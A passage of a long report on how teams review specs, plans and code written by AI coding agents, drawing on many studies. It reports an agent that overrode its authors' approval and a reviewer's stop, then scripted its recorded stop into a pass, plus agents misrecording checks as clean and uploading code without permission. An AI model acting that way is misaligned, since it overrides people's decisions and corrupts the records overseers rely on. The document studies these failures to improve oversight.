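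4. After each block of tasks, the coordinating agent compares the project's files with an earlier inventory. If it finds a change that no task declared, it must stop.

Abdo and Brom analysed the records of nine features in seven projects that they ran themselves in September and October 2026, almost entirely with Claude Opus 5. Only four features produced software, and the others produced books, a research dossier and the paper itself. Agents completed 288 of the 581 planned tasks.

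The coding agents mostly kept to their files. In 247 checks, the coordinating agent reported undeclared changes 11 times. One came from a coding agent, and six came from a program that synchronised the project folder with the cloud. The checks stopped the work four times, once because of the coding agent's change. These figures undercount the undeclared changes, because the coordinating agent wrote the records. Abdo and Brom found others that it had recorded as clean or had included in a new inventory.

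In one book project, the coordinating agent bypassed both the authors' approval and a stop from the reviewing agent. It asked the authors whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them, took their unclear reply as consent, and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved the tasks. Within two minutes, the coordinating agent edited them and sent them out without asking the authors. When the authors noticed, they ordered it to restore the original figures.

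The next check found undeclared changes, and the coordinating agent recorded a stop. Seconds later, it ran a script to change that verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed on record, but the agent kept working. The approval had no force because the same agent ran the check and decided whether to obey it.

Written limits still have some effect. Abdo and Brom cite a pilot by Qu and colleagues in which Claude Code, running another company's model, never went beyond its task when the prompt stated what was out of scope. When the researchers removed only that statement, the agent went beyond its task in 17.1% of runs. So limits are worth putting in an approved plan, but a team can't assume the agent will respect them.

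Abdo and Brom suggest that ordinary software should run the checks and impose stops that the agent can't override. They haven't tested this, though Consort, one of the frameworks mentioned earlier, uses controls that the agent can't bypass. Even if strictly enforced, their file check would miss some plan deviations because it detects only which files changed. If a task allows the agent to edit the refund file, the agent can add code there that bypasses the payments module, and the check will still pass.

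A recorded approval may not come from a person. Abdo and Brom cite a study by Manji of a fintech startup that had begun requiring approval from someone other than the author. Of the 263 merges that followed, 71 were approved only by an agent using the tech lead's account.

Reviewers also need to read the documents carefully. In the four projects with surviving reports, the reviewing agent found at least one defect serious enough to block approval in 15 of 20 first drafts, including every spec and every task list. Common problems were technical claims without evidence, subjective acceptance criteria and checks that nobody could run as written. Abdo and Brom didn't verify these findings, and the agent may have objected too readily, since it found problems in 106 of 111 reviews. But if even half of its objections were sound, approving a first draft without careful review would often mean approving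 a faulty document.

The study has weaknesses as evidence about agents in general. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users, Claude Code did much of the analysis, and there was no comparison without the gates. It doesn't establish how often agents ignore an approval, but it shows that a capable model sometimes will.

### The waterfall objection

Scott Logic's developer calls Spec Kit a return to waterfall development, in which a team finishes the requirements and design before it starts to code. Most of the industry moved to shorter cycles, partly because people often discover what they want only when they see working software. Böckeler also doubts that a lot of up-front design is a good idea. In her experience, teams stay in control by taking small steps.

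GitHub replies that changing the documents no longer takes much work. A developer can update the spec and have the agent regenerate the plan and redo the code. Kiro can also limit how much it redoes. According to Sharma, changing a task in the quick mode affects only the task list, while changing the design makes Kiro rebuild the design and the tasks.

This answers part of the objection. A wrong requirement in a traditional waterfall project could go unnoticed for months, whereas Scott Logic's developer had a running app after about four hours. However, GitHub's reply considers the time it takes to write a document but not the time it takes to read it. The agent took eight and a half minutes to write the plan and its supporting files, and the developer took two hours to review them. If they had changed the spec and regenerated everything, they would have had to find the differences in 2,067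 lines of Markdown. A tool could highlight the changes, but the developer would then be reviewing diffs of documents instead of code.

Agents can also redraft code quickly. Scott Logic's developer argues that they make short cycles even more appealing, because a person can try the software within minutes and throw away what doesn't work. Trying the app immediately revealed the unloaded list, which hours of reading documents had not done. This argument seems right for a small feature that one person can test by hand, to the extent that a wrong attempt does little harm. It is weaker when a mistake is hard to notice or undo, as with the double refund.

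In his essay for O'Reilly, Eisele wants to keep the short cycles and small releases but specify each piece of work properly. He argues that if a team can turn a vague idea into a large system in a morning, it needs to find out by lunchtime if the idea was wrong. A team can work this way with Spec Kit or Kiro if it keeps each spec small.

### When a detailed spec pays off

InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (September 2026) provides the best test of how a spec affects a reviewer's work. Five experienced reviewers each examined two AI-written banking services, which they couldn't run. They had an approved spec and design with 20 rules the code had to follow for one service, but only the code and a description of its public functions for the other.

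Reviewers found about 52% of the defects with or without the spec, but took 48 minutes with it and 27 without it. In the earlier formula, a diff takes the same time to read whether or not a spec exists, but here the spec made reading the code take 1.8 times as long.

Reviewers with the spec tied 81% of their findings to a particular rule, compared with none for reviewers without it, who had no list of rules to cite. InfoQ's author presents this as the main benefit, since it shows whether behaviour that looks wrong breaks an agreed rule. With only five reviewers and two programs, the study can't rule out that having the spec modestly affects the number of defects found. People missed nearly half the defects, so reading the code doesn't guarantee finding them either.

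The same article reports a test of whether specs help agents write better code. On the banking task, a weaker model's pass rate rose from 23.8% to 45% when it wrote a spec and then built from it in a separate step. A strong model gained only about two points. On simple tasks, asking the model to think about edge cases first worked about as well as asking for a spec (95% and 92%, against 59% for code alone). The banking result comes from only four runs per method, and the separate step gave the model a second pass at the problem, so the spec may not account for the whole gain.

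The InfoQ article concludes that detailed specs are worth the effort for difficult tasks with many constraints, especially in regulated fields, when the model is capable but imperfect. They aren't worth it for prototypes or for tasks that the agent reliably gets right the first time. Eisele says that a small task needs a goal, a few examples and clear acceptance criteria, and that exploratory work needs boundaries more than detailed outcomes. He recommends more specification for predictable work, such as forms that create and edit records, because such work is easy to test.

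The go-kart feature was that kind of predictable work, yet the specs made it much slower. The likely reason is that Scott Logic's developer got thousands of lines of prose, which only a person could check. Eisele wants much of the specification to be tests that a computer can rerun after every change. He also advises teams to delete design prose once the code and tests express the same thing, because an agent may otherwise try to follow both the old design and the current code. He would keep what code expresses badly, such as business reasons and safety constraints. People would then have much less to read, and most of it would concern decisions that only they can make.

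## How teams that write specifications review them

The best evidence on whether people read the specifications comes from *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Google. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built and released a tool for spec-driven development, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments and the spec files in 266 public repositories.

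### Who writes the specs and who reads them

Agents drafted the specs for nearly all the interviewees. The person told the agent what they wanted, either by answering its questions or by giving it an existing requirements document, and then corrected the draft. People wrote specs by hand mainly for their most uncertain work.

Some interviewees learned from the draft how the agent had understood their request and what they themselves still had to decide. One reads each draft asking, "is that what I want?" Reviewing the draft this way can catch a misunderstood request before any code exists.

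Most of the tools' users don't read that closely. Of the 13 interviewees who hadn't released a tool, three reviewed specs in full, six skimmed them or read parts, and four left the review mainly to other agents. Those who read everything typically worked in organisations where product managers, senior engineers and tech leads reviewed specs together, so how closely people read may depend more on where they work than on their own habits.

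The paper's appendices list how each interviewee read specs and how they worked. Matching the two lists gives this table:

| Way of working | Read specs in full | Skimmed or read parts | Left it mainly to agents | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each stage of each change | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Approve the spec, then let agents work with little supervision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Design the whole system before any code | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
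| Not classified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ten people who approved the spec and then let the agents work alone came closest to upstream review, but only three of them read the spec in full. Six skimmed it or left it to agents, and four of those six aren't on the study's list of people who set acceptance criteria or defined the tests themselves. Judging by these labels, those four accepted software without fully reading the spec or defining the tests. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the interviewees had volunteered to talk about spec-driven development, so they were probably keener on it than most developers.

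Skimming parts of a specification can be sensible. One toolmaker pointed out that the problem statement, key decisions and acceptance criteria describe what the person wants, while the rest is context for the agent. In the invented refund example, the manager could skip the data model and still notice that staff can enter any amount.

However, specs often mix the two kinds of material. Agarwal and colleagues had a language model judge a sample of 1,000 specs, and they estimate that 77.6% contain implementation detail, an account of how to build the software. In 58.2%, this detail takes up at least a section. About three-quarters of the specs with such detail name particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. Users of Spec Kit and OpenSpec, another free toolkit, are told to keep implementation detail out of the spec.

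Interviewees added implementation detail to specifications where they didn't trust the agent to do the job, or where it couldn't know about the team's internal systems. But a manager can't easily judge a page of function names, and the page goes out of date when someone renames a function, even if the software behaves the same.

Many teams could probably read the spec itself in full, so length alone doesn't explain the skimming. The median Spec Kit spec in the repositories has 1,286 words, which would take about 13 minutes at Monperrus's reading speed of 100 words a minute. The median for Kiro is 877 words, or about nine minutes. Plans, designs and task lists come in separate files, and those took most of the reading time in Scott Logic's trial. Some interviewees did complain about long specs written by agents.

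Many changes never get a spec. Interviewees commonly skipped specs for small tasks and bugs, and one said there was no time for them when fixing an urgent problem in a live system. About 82% of specs in the repositories describe new features. If a team kept these habits but stopped reading diffs, nobody would review its bug fixes or emergency changes.

### What public repositories record

Alongside the paper, Agarwal and colleagues released SpecMine, a collection of 470,795 spec files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories. Nearly all the files date from 2025 or later. To exclude homework and abandoned experiments, the researchers kept only repositories with a recognised tool, an open-source licence, at least ten stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) and at least ten commits (saved sets of changes) that touched specs. They applied the same filters to a separately collected set of Kiro projects.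 This left 266 repositories with 36,890 specs, 78% of them from OpenSpec.

These projects show little sign that anyone besides the author reads the specs. Of the spec files with a recorded history, 98.3% have a single author, and in 63% of the repositories only one person has committed a change to a spec. Bots wrote 68.5% of the 1,731 comments attached to particular lines of a spec. People wrote the other 545, mostly as replies, and started only 112 comment threads across all 36,890 files, in 31 repositories.

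These figures can't show that the specs went unread. A developer who spends an hour correcting an agent's draft in the chat window before committing it leaves the same record as one who commits the draft without opening it: one author, one commit and no comments. Colleagues may also discuss a spec in a meeting, or read it carefully and have nothing to add. The team reviews that interviewees described took place inside organisations, whose private repositories aren't in SpecMine.

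The figure for revisions is weaker still. A single commit is recorded for 81.5% of the files, partly because of how OpenSpec stores them. OpenSpec writes a separate spec for each change and moves it to an archive when the change is complete. The researchers' histories don't follow a file to its new location, so they leave out any earlier commits. Archived specs make up just over half the sample, and 95.4% of them have one commit, compared with 47.4% of the specs that OpenSpec keeps as a current description of the software. Even a file with one commit may have gone through several drafts before it was committed.

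In a wider set of 5,979 pull requests that touched a spec, 81.2% also changed code. If colleagues first see the spec in that pull request, the code will often exist already, and an objection to the spec then means redoing work. Some teams may open the pull request with only the spec and add the code after approval, and the 81.2% would include those cases too.

### Instruction files and AI reviewers

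Teams that use agents also keep standing instructions for them in repository files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The instructions cover which conventions to follow, which commands to run and which files to leave alone. Spec Kit's constitution has a similar role. Because an instruction file affects every later change, a bad line in it can do more damage than a bad spec.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files in 2,246 repositories with more than 100 stars each. They counted a review as substantive if at least one comment raised a concern about the instruction file. They report that 71.9% of the pull requests received no substantive review, though their count of 792 that did implies 72.4%.

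Every pull request in the sample had at least one review comment from an account other than the author's, but in 949 cases reviewers commented on other parts of the pull request and ignored the instructions. The instructions were easy to ignore because 69% of the pull requests also changed other files, most often code. A spec submitted in the same pull request as its code could be overlooked in the same way.

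The 71.9% may overstate the share of instruction files that nobody read, because the study counts a reviewer who studied the file, found nothing wrong and wrote "looks good to me" the same as one who never opened it. On the other hand, the study left out pull requests with no review comments, as well as less popular projects, where Yang and colleagues expect even less review.

The study is also relevant to the interviewees who let agents review their specs. When AI reviewers commented on instruction files, 39.5% of their comments only summarised the change. The problems they raised were mostly about formatting, broken references and inconsistencies. People pointed out that something was missing in 24.6% of their comments, compared with 5.4% for the AI reviewers. People also asked more often whether a rule was true or necessary.

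Yang and colleagues ran the review functions of three coding agents on 446 of the pull requests to see whether AI reviewers could do better when asked. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns about these pull requests that the researchers judged valid. OpenCode found 3.9% of them, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together the three found 6.9%. None noticed any of the 38 cases in which the instructions referred to something that had never existed. In one case, OpenCode praised the folder structure even though the file mentioned a folder that didn't exist.

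Where the researchers knew the outcome, the original author had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed, so at least some of those concerns mattered. But two people reviewing the same file would also raise different points, and the study doesn't measure how often a second human reviewer would have raised the same concerns as the first. It also gave the agents no credit for valid concerns that the human reviewers hadn't raised. Each agent ran only once and reviewed whole pull requests, in which the instruction file was often a small part.

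So an AI reviewer might be more useful than the 3.9% figure suggests. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, an agent with a fixed list of defects flagged many problems in specs and task lists. An agent can check whether a criterion is measurable or a reference is broken, but it is much less likely to notice a missing requirement that only someone who knows the project could supply, such as the rule about loyalty points.

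### How these teams check the code

Nearly all the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed relied mainly on tests that agents had written. Most used end-to-end or acceptance tests, which check what the whole program does. Only some also reviewed the code by hand. One toolmaker said "I'm not reading it" about a thousand-line change, but reads specs in full.

Some interviewees insisted that an agent must never review its own work, because it can repeat the same misunderstanding in the spec, the code and the tests. A different agent might help, but not if it assumes a mistaken spec is correct.

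Passing tests also mean little to someone who doesn't know what they check. For *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), Claudino, Xing and colleagues interviewed a developer whose agents report that hundreds of tests passed, but who has little idea what those tests cover.

Eleven of the 21 people in the Carnegie Mellon and Google study set or checked the acceptance criteria, defined the tests that agents then wrote, or reviewed the agents' tests. Two of these 11 described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that human effort may be better spent on acceptance criteria than on reading code line by line. That could be right, but the comparison measures how people feel about verification. Someone whose criteria all pass may feel confident because nothing reveals the bugs that the criteria miss. The researchers acknowledge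 that they can't show these practices prevented any defects.

Interviewees also reported that agents departed from specs when writing code, and that specs went out of date as the code changed. Some built their own checks for these mismatches. An automatic comparison can detect a mismatch, but a person still has to decide whether the spec or the code is wrong. The comparison may also be unreliable. One toolmaker said that a command for verifying code against its spec worked about half the time.

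### Whether better specs go with better code

Most interviewees thought specs made their agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate the effect of the specs from that of improvements in the models over the same period. One team on Reddit compared spec-driven work with direct prompting. The spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for) and took about twice as long. After months, the team still couldn't prove that the specs had improved the code.

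Claudino and colleagues looked for a relationship across 114 open-source repositories. They scored the specs, plans and task lists on ten qualities, seven of them from an international standard for software requirements. Each quality earned zero to three points, for a maximum of 30. A spec might earn full marks for clarity by requiring a query to return results within five seconds on networks of up to 500 devices, instead of just requiring it to be fast. Two researchers scored a shared subset first and gave the same mark about 80% of the time.

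They then analysed the code in 100 of the repositories with SonarQube, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns, and collected development records for 109. The table gives the median for each group:

| Measure | Spec score 18 or less | 19–22 | 23 or more | Cliff's δ | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.235 | −0.171 | −0.183 |
| Suspected vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.274 | 0.092 | −0.286 | −0.134 |
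| Complexity per 1,000 lines | 162.3 | 161.7 | 137.2 | −0.419 | −0.206 |
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% | −0.333 | −0.210 |
| Contributors | 3 | 5.5 | 12.5 | +0.241 | +0.201 |

Complexity here counts the separate paths that a program can take through its code. Cliff's δ compares a random repository from the top group with a random one from the bottom group:

δ = P(top has the higher value) − P(top has the lower value)

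For complexity, δ is −0.419. Ignoring ties, this means the repository with the better spec has the less complex code (1 + 0.419)/2 = 71% of the time. The figure is 67% for bug-fix commits. For suspected bugs it is 59%, not far from the 50% expected by chance.

Spearman's ρ measures how closely two rankings of all the repositories agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). The values here are small. Squaring the value for bug-fix commits gives 0.21² = 0.044, so the ranking by spec score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ranking by bug fixes.

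Bug fixes drop from 20.4% in the bottom group to 11.8% in the top group, but the middle group is at 20.0%, almost the same as the bottom. The middle group also has the most suspected vulnerabilities. The researchers tested only for differences in the direction they had predicted. A test that allowed for either direction would roughly double the p-values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce such a gap. The p-value for the difference in bug fixes between the top and bottom groups would rise from 0.034 to about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference in complexity would remain significant.

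Even a strong association wouldn't show that good specs cause good code. The projects with the best specs had a median of 12.5 contributors, while those with the worst had three. A larger team may have more people to write specs, test the software and review the code, any of which could reduce bugs. Claudino and colleagues note that the influence may also run the other way, with larger projects investing more in their specs. They treat all these associations as hypotheses for others to test.

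The study's measures also have problems. A project that adds features quickly will have a lower share of bug-fix commits even if it has just as many bugs. The count also depends on developers starting their commit messages with a word such as "fix". SonarQube can find code that looks faulty, but it can't check whether the program does what the requester wanted. For example, it wouldn't flag a refund page that let staff enter any amount. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about misread intent, the fault that spec review should be best at catching.

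It also measures the quality of the documents, not whether anybody reviewed them. An agent could write a detailed, consistent spec that nobody reads. One developer rejected the idea of tracing every requirement to its implementation because "nobody will be interested in reading all the things that agents created."

Hill's working paper *Does Spec-Driven Development Reduce Defects?* (2026) covers far more work, with 88,052 pull requests from 119 open-source repositories, but it defines spec-driven development loosely. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Hill looks for signs such as a linked issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests), a reference to a specification or design document, or structured requirements in the pull request's description. A pull request linked to a two-line bug report could count as spec-driven even if nobody had approved a spec before the code existed.

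That definition makes it hard to learn about upstream review from any difference in defects. Developers who link issues and write structured descriptions may also test more carefully, which would make specs look more effective than they are. Pull requests with linked issues may also include more fixes to code that was already prone to bugs, which would make specs look less effective. And if a team usually writes requirements only for its largest changes, those changes have more room for defects.

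A controlled experiment could avoid these problems by giving the same tasks to agents with and without a spec. As InfoQ advises, the experiment should also control for the extra reasoning a model does when it writes a spec.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the gain from writing a spec may come from the developer working out what they want before they delegate the work. They propose comparing three conditions: the agent gets a spec, someone writes a spec but the agent never sees it, or there is no spec. If the hidden spec helps almost as much as the visible one, then the thinking matters more than the document, and developers who let one agent draft the spec and another review it would miss most of the benefit.

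## Approving a plan before the agent starts

Many changes never get a spec, but a developer can still ask the agent for a plan. The agent writes the plan after looking through the code, so a reviewer can use it to judge whether the change will fit the existing software, which is hard to tell from a spec.

People increasingly plan together with their agents. In a survey by Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, the 171 respondents who used coding agents thought a person and an agent should share planning about equally. The researchers had also analysed 2025 writing by four prominent early adopters, who did the planning themselves.

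### How approval works in Claude Code

Anthropic's *permission modes* describes the process for Claude Code:

1. The developer switches the agent to plan mode, either for the session or for a single request.
2. The agent reads files and runs commands to explore the project, but doesn't edit the source code.
3. It writes a plan and presents it.
4. The developer edits the plan in a text editor, tells the agent what to change, or approves it.
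5. After approval, the agent leaves plan mode and starts editing.

The exploration isn't strictly read-only, because the commands the agent runs can have effects outside the source code. By default, a second model, called a classifier, reviews most of these commands and lets the acceptable ones run without asking the developer. In terminal sessions where the developer has enabled the option to bypass permission checks, the block on editing doesn't apply.

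When developers approve a plan, they also choose how closely to supervise the rest of the work. They can approve each edit or start auto mode, in which the agent works without routine permission requests and a classifier reviews its actions. A developer who chooses auto mode may have nothing more to decide until the code is finished. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

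The classifier blocks actions that go beyond the request, involve unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to come from hostile text the agent has read. This makes the agent safer to leave unattended, but it doesn't show that the code follows the plan. If the agent in the refund example bypassed the payments module, the classifier would probably allow it, because it would be an ordinary edit made in response to the request.

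Two details of the interface affect how far an approval can be relied on. Shift+Tab normally switches between modes, but it approves the plan if the developer presses it while the approval prompt is open. A developer who only wants to leave plan mode has to press Escape first. An optional setting also lets the developer approve the plan and clear the conversation that led to it. If the shop manager mentioned loyalty points in that conversation but the agent left them out of the plan, the requirement is lost when the conversation is cleared.

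### What developers take a plan to prove

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Participants often put effort into their plans. They questioned the agent about its design, broke large tasks into small ones, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves for the agent to build on. They wanted to settle the design early so that they would have less to review and repair later.

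Participants in a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched the agent while it worked. When it finished, many relied on shortcuts, and the researchers cite five who treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One of them objects to anything they don't like in the plan and doesn't care what the agent does between the plan and the finished work. Another found critiquing every step too slow, so they now settle the requirements, the technical spec and the plan in turn, then write tasks for the agent to follow "blindly".

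That second participant had also seen an agent make an important technical decision and then make a different one hours later. A written plan is a sensible remedy, but only if the agent keeps following it. Otherwise, a reviewer who reads only the plan will have an inaccurate description of the code.

The shortcut can fail even if the agent follows the plan exactly. The refund plan, for instance, left out simultaneous requests, so code that follows it can pay out twice. One participant described a similar problem with a journey from X to Y that includes a break at T. An agent given only that outline writes code that stops at T, but the developer would have wanted the length of the break to be adjustable.

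Participants also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One said it is easier to look at test results than to read the code. Several recognised that this shortcut depends on the quality of the tests. It is safe only if the tests cover every behaviour that matters, expect the right answers, and can't be passed by code that lacks the behaviour. The shop's two tests don't meet these conditions, since code that never sends any money can pass both.

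Reviewing both the plan and the tests can still miss errors. For example, if the plan calls for using the payments module but the agent bypasses it, the tests may pass even though the accounts are wrong. Someone approving a plan could therefore check, for each main decision, whether any test would fail if the agent ignored it. If none would, somebody has to check that decision in the code or write another test.

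One participant said that if people reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them, and the spec completely captured what the product manager or designer wanted, "we can treat the source folder as a complete black box". When the requirements changed, people would update the tests and the agent would regenerate all the code.

This is close to Jain's proposal, but it states the conditions under which the approach would work. Those conditions are very demanding because someone still has to think of every test that matters. Regenerating the code is also risky because any behaviour the tests don't cover could change each time, and customers may depend on that behaviour even though nobody wrote it down.

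Other participants worked differently. One reads and approves every line of code for serious projects, because colleagues make decisions that rely on that participant knowing exactly how the code works. Participants mostly delegated small tasks, where an agent has less room to depart from a plan and mistakes are easier to find. The interviews can't show how common the shortcuts are. Dhanorkar and colleagues also didn't measure how many defects the shortcuts let through, which would take an experiment with known faults in the code.

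### How often agents depart from their plans

No published study appears to measure how often a current commercial coding agent departs from a plan that a person has approved. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested agents built on three openly available models. Each agent wrote its own plan and then worked one step at a time, with the plan in its instructions but nothing to enforce it. A program checked whether the agent had carried out every checkable step in the planned order, allowing extra actions in between.

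On 500 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agents kept to their plans in 25.4% of runs with DeepSeek-V4, 23.5% with Qwen3.6 and 12.1% with Gemma 4. They kept to longer plans less often. Depending on the model, they followed 13–26% of plans with four or five steps and 4–16% of plans with six or seven.

An agent that carries out two steps in the opposite order fails the check even if the resulting code is exactly what it planned, so these figures don't mean that 75–88% of the finished changes differed from the plan. It also isn't always clear what counts as following a plan. When Oota and colleagues compared the program's verdicts with those of two people, the program agreed only weakly with each person (κ of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the two people agreed with each other hardly any better (0.35). That comparison used simulated household tasks, so the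 program's accuracy on coding tasks is uncertain.

The study of generic bug-fixing plans by Liu and colleagues measures something similar. Its compliance score combines three numbers:

PC = (C × O × F)^(1/3)

C is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out, and O is the share it carried out in the right order. F is 1 unless the agent added phases that weren't in the plan. Suppose the plan is to find the bug, reproduce it, fix it and validate the fix, but the agent only finds and fixes it. C and O are both 0.5 and F is 1, so the agent scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.63 even though it tested nothing. An agent that completes every phase could score 1 while bypassing the payments module, because the score doesn't measure the code's design.

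Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake. In some of the runs that Liu and colleagues examined by hand, the plan required the agent to reproduce the bug first, and the agent wrote a faulty test and then repeatedly changed the code to satisfy it. Without a plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug. Plans with a missing phase also tended to give worse results than no plan. Approving a plan carelessly could therefore be worse than letting the agent work without one. Developers also need to know when the agent has departed from a plan so they can judge whether the departure was justified.

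How good a plan looks is also a poor guide to whether the work will succeed, at least in the household tasks. Oota and colleagues had a language model rate the plans, and the correlation between rating and success was never stronger than 0.181. The ratings therefore accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success (0.181 squared). Most plans received high ratings, which leaves less room for a correlation, and an experienced developer might judge them better. Still, the result suggests that the interviewees who judged the agent's work by how good its plan looked risked being misled.

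It may help to enforce the plan by having a separate program control the order of work, as Abdo and Brom suggest. When Oota and colleagues did this, DeepSeek-V4 fixed 44.2% of the bugs with the best of four arrangements, compared with 36.0% when the plan was only in its instructions and 38.4% with no plan. The best arrangement also divided the task among several workers, which may account for some of the gain.

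*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined whether commercial agents obey the standing instructions in files such as AGENTS.md. It checked 2,053 of these instructions against commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. The instructions about architecture are the most similar to the design choices in a plan. On average, 38.2% of the relevant commits complied with them, and at least half of these architecture instructions had no compliant commits. About a quarter of all the instructions applied to only one commit, so they could only score 0% or 100%. Agents probably follow a plan they have just written more closely than one line in a standing file, so these rates are a poor estimate of how often agents deviate from plans, but they add to Abdo and Brom's evidence that agents don't always obey written rules.

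### What developers check after the agent finishes

If approving a plan doesn't guarantee the result, it matters what developers check afterwards. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Respondents could choose several ways of reviewing agents' code:

| Way of reviewing the code | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Compare the output with the requirements | 63% |
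| Inspect diffs | 56% |
| Focus on understanding the approach | 53% |
| Rely on automated tests or similar checks | 38% |
| Rely on another developer | 21% |
| Rely on another AI tool | 12% |

Of the 202 people who answered a separate question, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents produce. Yet more than half still inspect diffs, which suggests that many developers use a method they think can't keep up.

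The 38% for automated tests is low compared with the Carnegie Mellon and Google interviews, in which nearly everyone relied mainly on tests. The survey wasn't limited to people who work from specs, and it included freelancers and interns.

Only 34% of developers surveyed gave agents a high degree of autonomy in planning, the lowest share for any of the 11 activities in the survey. Testing had the highest share, at 53%. Anyone who wants to stop reading the code would need to reverse this and supervise the tests most closely, because only the tests would catch mistakes before they reached users.

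Many developers also want the agent to check in if it departs from the plan they approved, so a single approval before the work starts doesn't meet their needs. About half of developers (51%) had intervened because an agent changed more than they had asked for. Of those, 59% wanted these check-ins, compared with 34% of the others.

The survey also gives reason to doubt that people approve things carefully, even when they review code carefully. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action for which an agent may need permission, such as running destructive commands or reading passwords. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference too small to rule out chance. The survey didn't ask about approving plans, which usually contain more to read than a permission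 request and may get more attention.

Developers reported all of this about themselves. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and a paid survey site, and rejected 380 of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to what active users of coding agents do.

### What plan review found in one project

One developer has published a detailed account of using Claude Code to redesign a chat product and connect it to a real language model. The work took 17 pull requests across two repositories. For each task, the agent read the request and the design files, then wrote a plan without being able to edit the code. Two reviewing agents criticised the plan, one focusing on architecture and security and the other on coding conventions. The developer read the plan only after these reviews, and in most cases something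 was still missing.

Reviewing agents found eight problems in the redesign plan, and a fresh review found four more. Reviewers also found 18 in the plan for connecting the language model, bringing the total to 30 known problems in the two plans. The project needed almost as many corrections, 32, after the agents had written the code. Those corrections cover all 17 pull requests and include failed merges and other mishaps, so comparing them with only the 12 problems in the redesign plan would understate how much plan review found.

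The table sorts the problems that the developer describes:

| Kind of problem | Found in the redesign plan | Found after the agent wrote code |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on other pages or users | A change of page width would have affected every user | A change of margin affected every mobile user |
| Structure and reuse | A sidebar was in the wrong layer, and a dialog duplicated an existing one | The agent had created style settings and never used them |
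| Technical fit | Icons and style settings were in a form the design library couldn't use | A button was inside a link |
| Appearance | None described | Icons, colours, line widths and rounded corners were wrong |
| Security | None described | Any user could write to any chat by changing an identifier in the request |
| Errors and interruptions | None described | The page hung after an error, and the app lost a response if the user disconnected |
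| What users can do | None described | Visitors who hadn't logged in couldn't copy text |
| Unauthorised actions | None described | The agent twice uploaded code to the shared repository without asking |

Most of the problems in the plan were about where code should go, what it should reuse and how widely a change would apply. A person or agent who knows the codebase can spot these before anyone writes the code, when they are easy to fix. A requester reading a spec probably wouldn't notice, for example, that a dialog already exists.

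Other faults arise only when the agent writes the code. The agent can use the wrong colour even if its plan to match the design is sound. The plan contained the width problem but not the similar margin problem, so nobody could have caught the margin problem by reading it. The security fault is less clear-cut. A careful reader could have asked who is allowed to write to a chat. But if the plan includes a permission check and the agent leaves it out, only the code or a test will reveal that.

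Another instance of the model that introduced the security fault found it, which is a counterexample to Jain's argument that a second agent has the same blind spots as the first. But both reviewing agents mistakenly defended the code's use of one read-only setting to hide the copy button and the buttons for rating a response. The developer saw that visitors could safely copy text, because copying changes nothing on the server, and the agent then separated the copy button from the rating buttons in two lines of code.

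By the developer's own count, none of the 32 faults reached users. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a team can approve plans and stop reviewing code, because the plan reviews supplemented code review and testing. The reviewing agents went through the full diff of the redesign four times before they had no more objections, and an agent also tested the running product in a browser.

The two unauthorised uploads also led to a standing rule that the agent must ask before it uploads anything, even if the developer has approved a plan that includes the upload.

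## StrongDM: software whose code no person reads

StrongDM sells software that controls who can access a company's systems. A team there went further than approving plans and banned people from reviewing code.

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) is the team's own account. Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, started the team on 14 July 2025 with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. In the first hour they wrote a charter with the instruction "Hands off!", meaning that nobody would write code by hand. McCarthy says this was only a hunch, but he had noticed a change in late 2024. Before then, an agent's mistakes piled up over a long task until the program collapsed. With a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, the program began to get more correct as the agent worked.

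By February 2026 the team prohibited people from writing or reviewing code, two rules that Jain also adopted. According to StrongDM's *Factory*, people still state what they want and correct the system that produces the software, which the team calls a software factory.

### Why the team hid its tests

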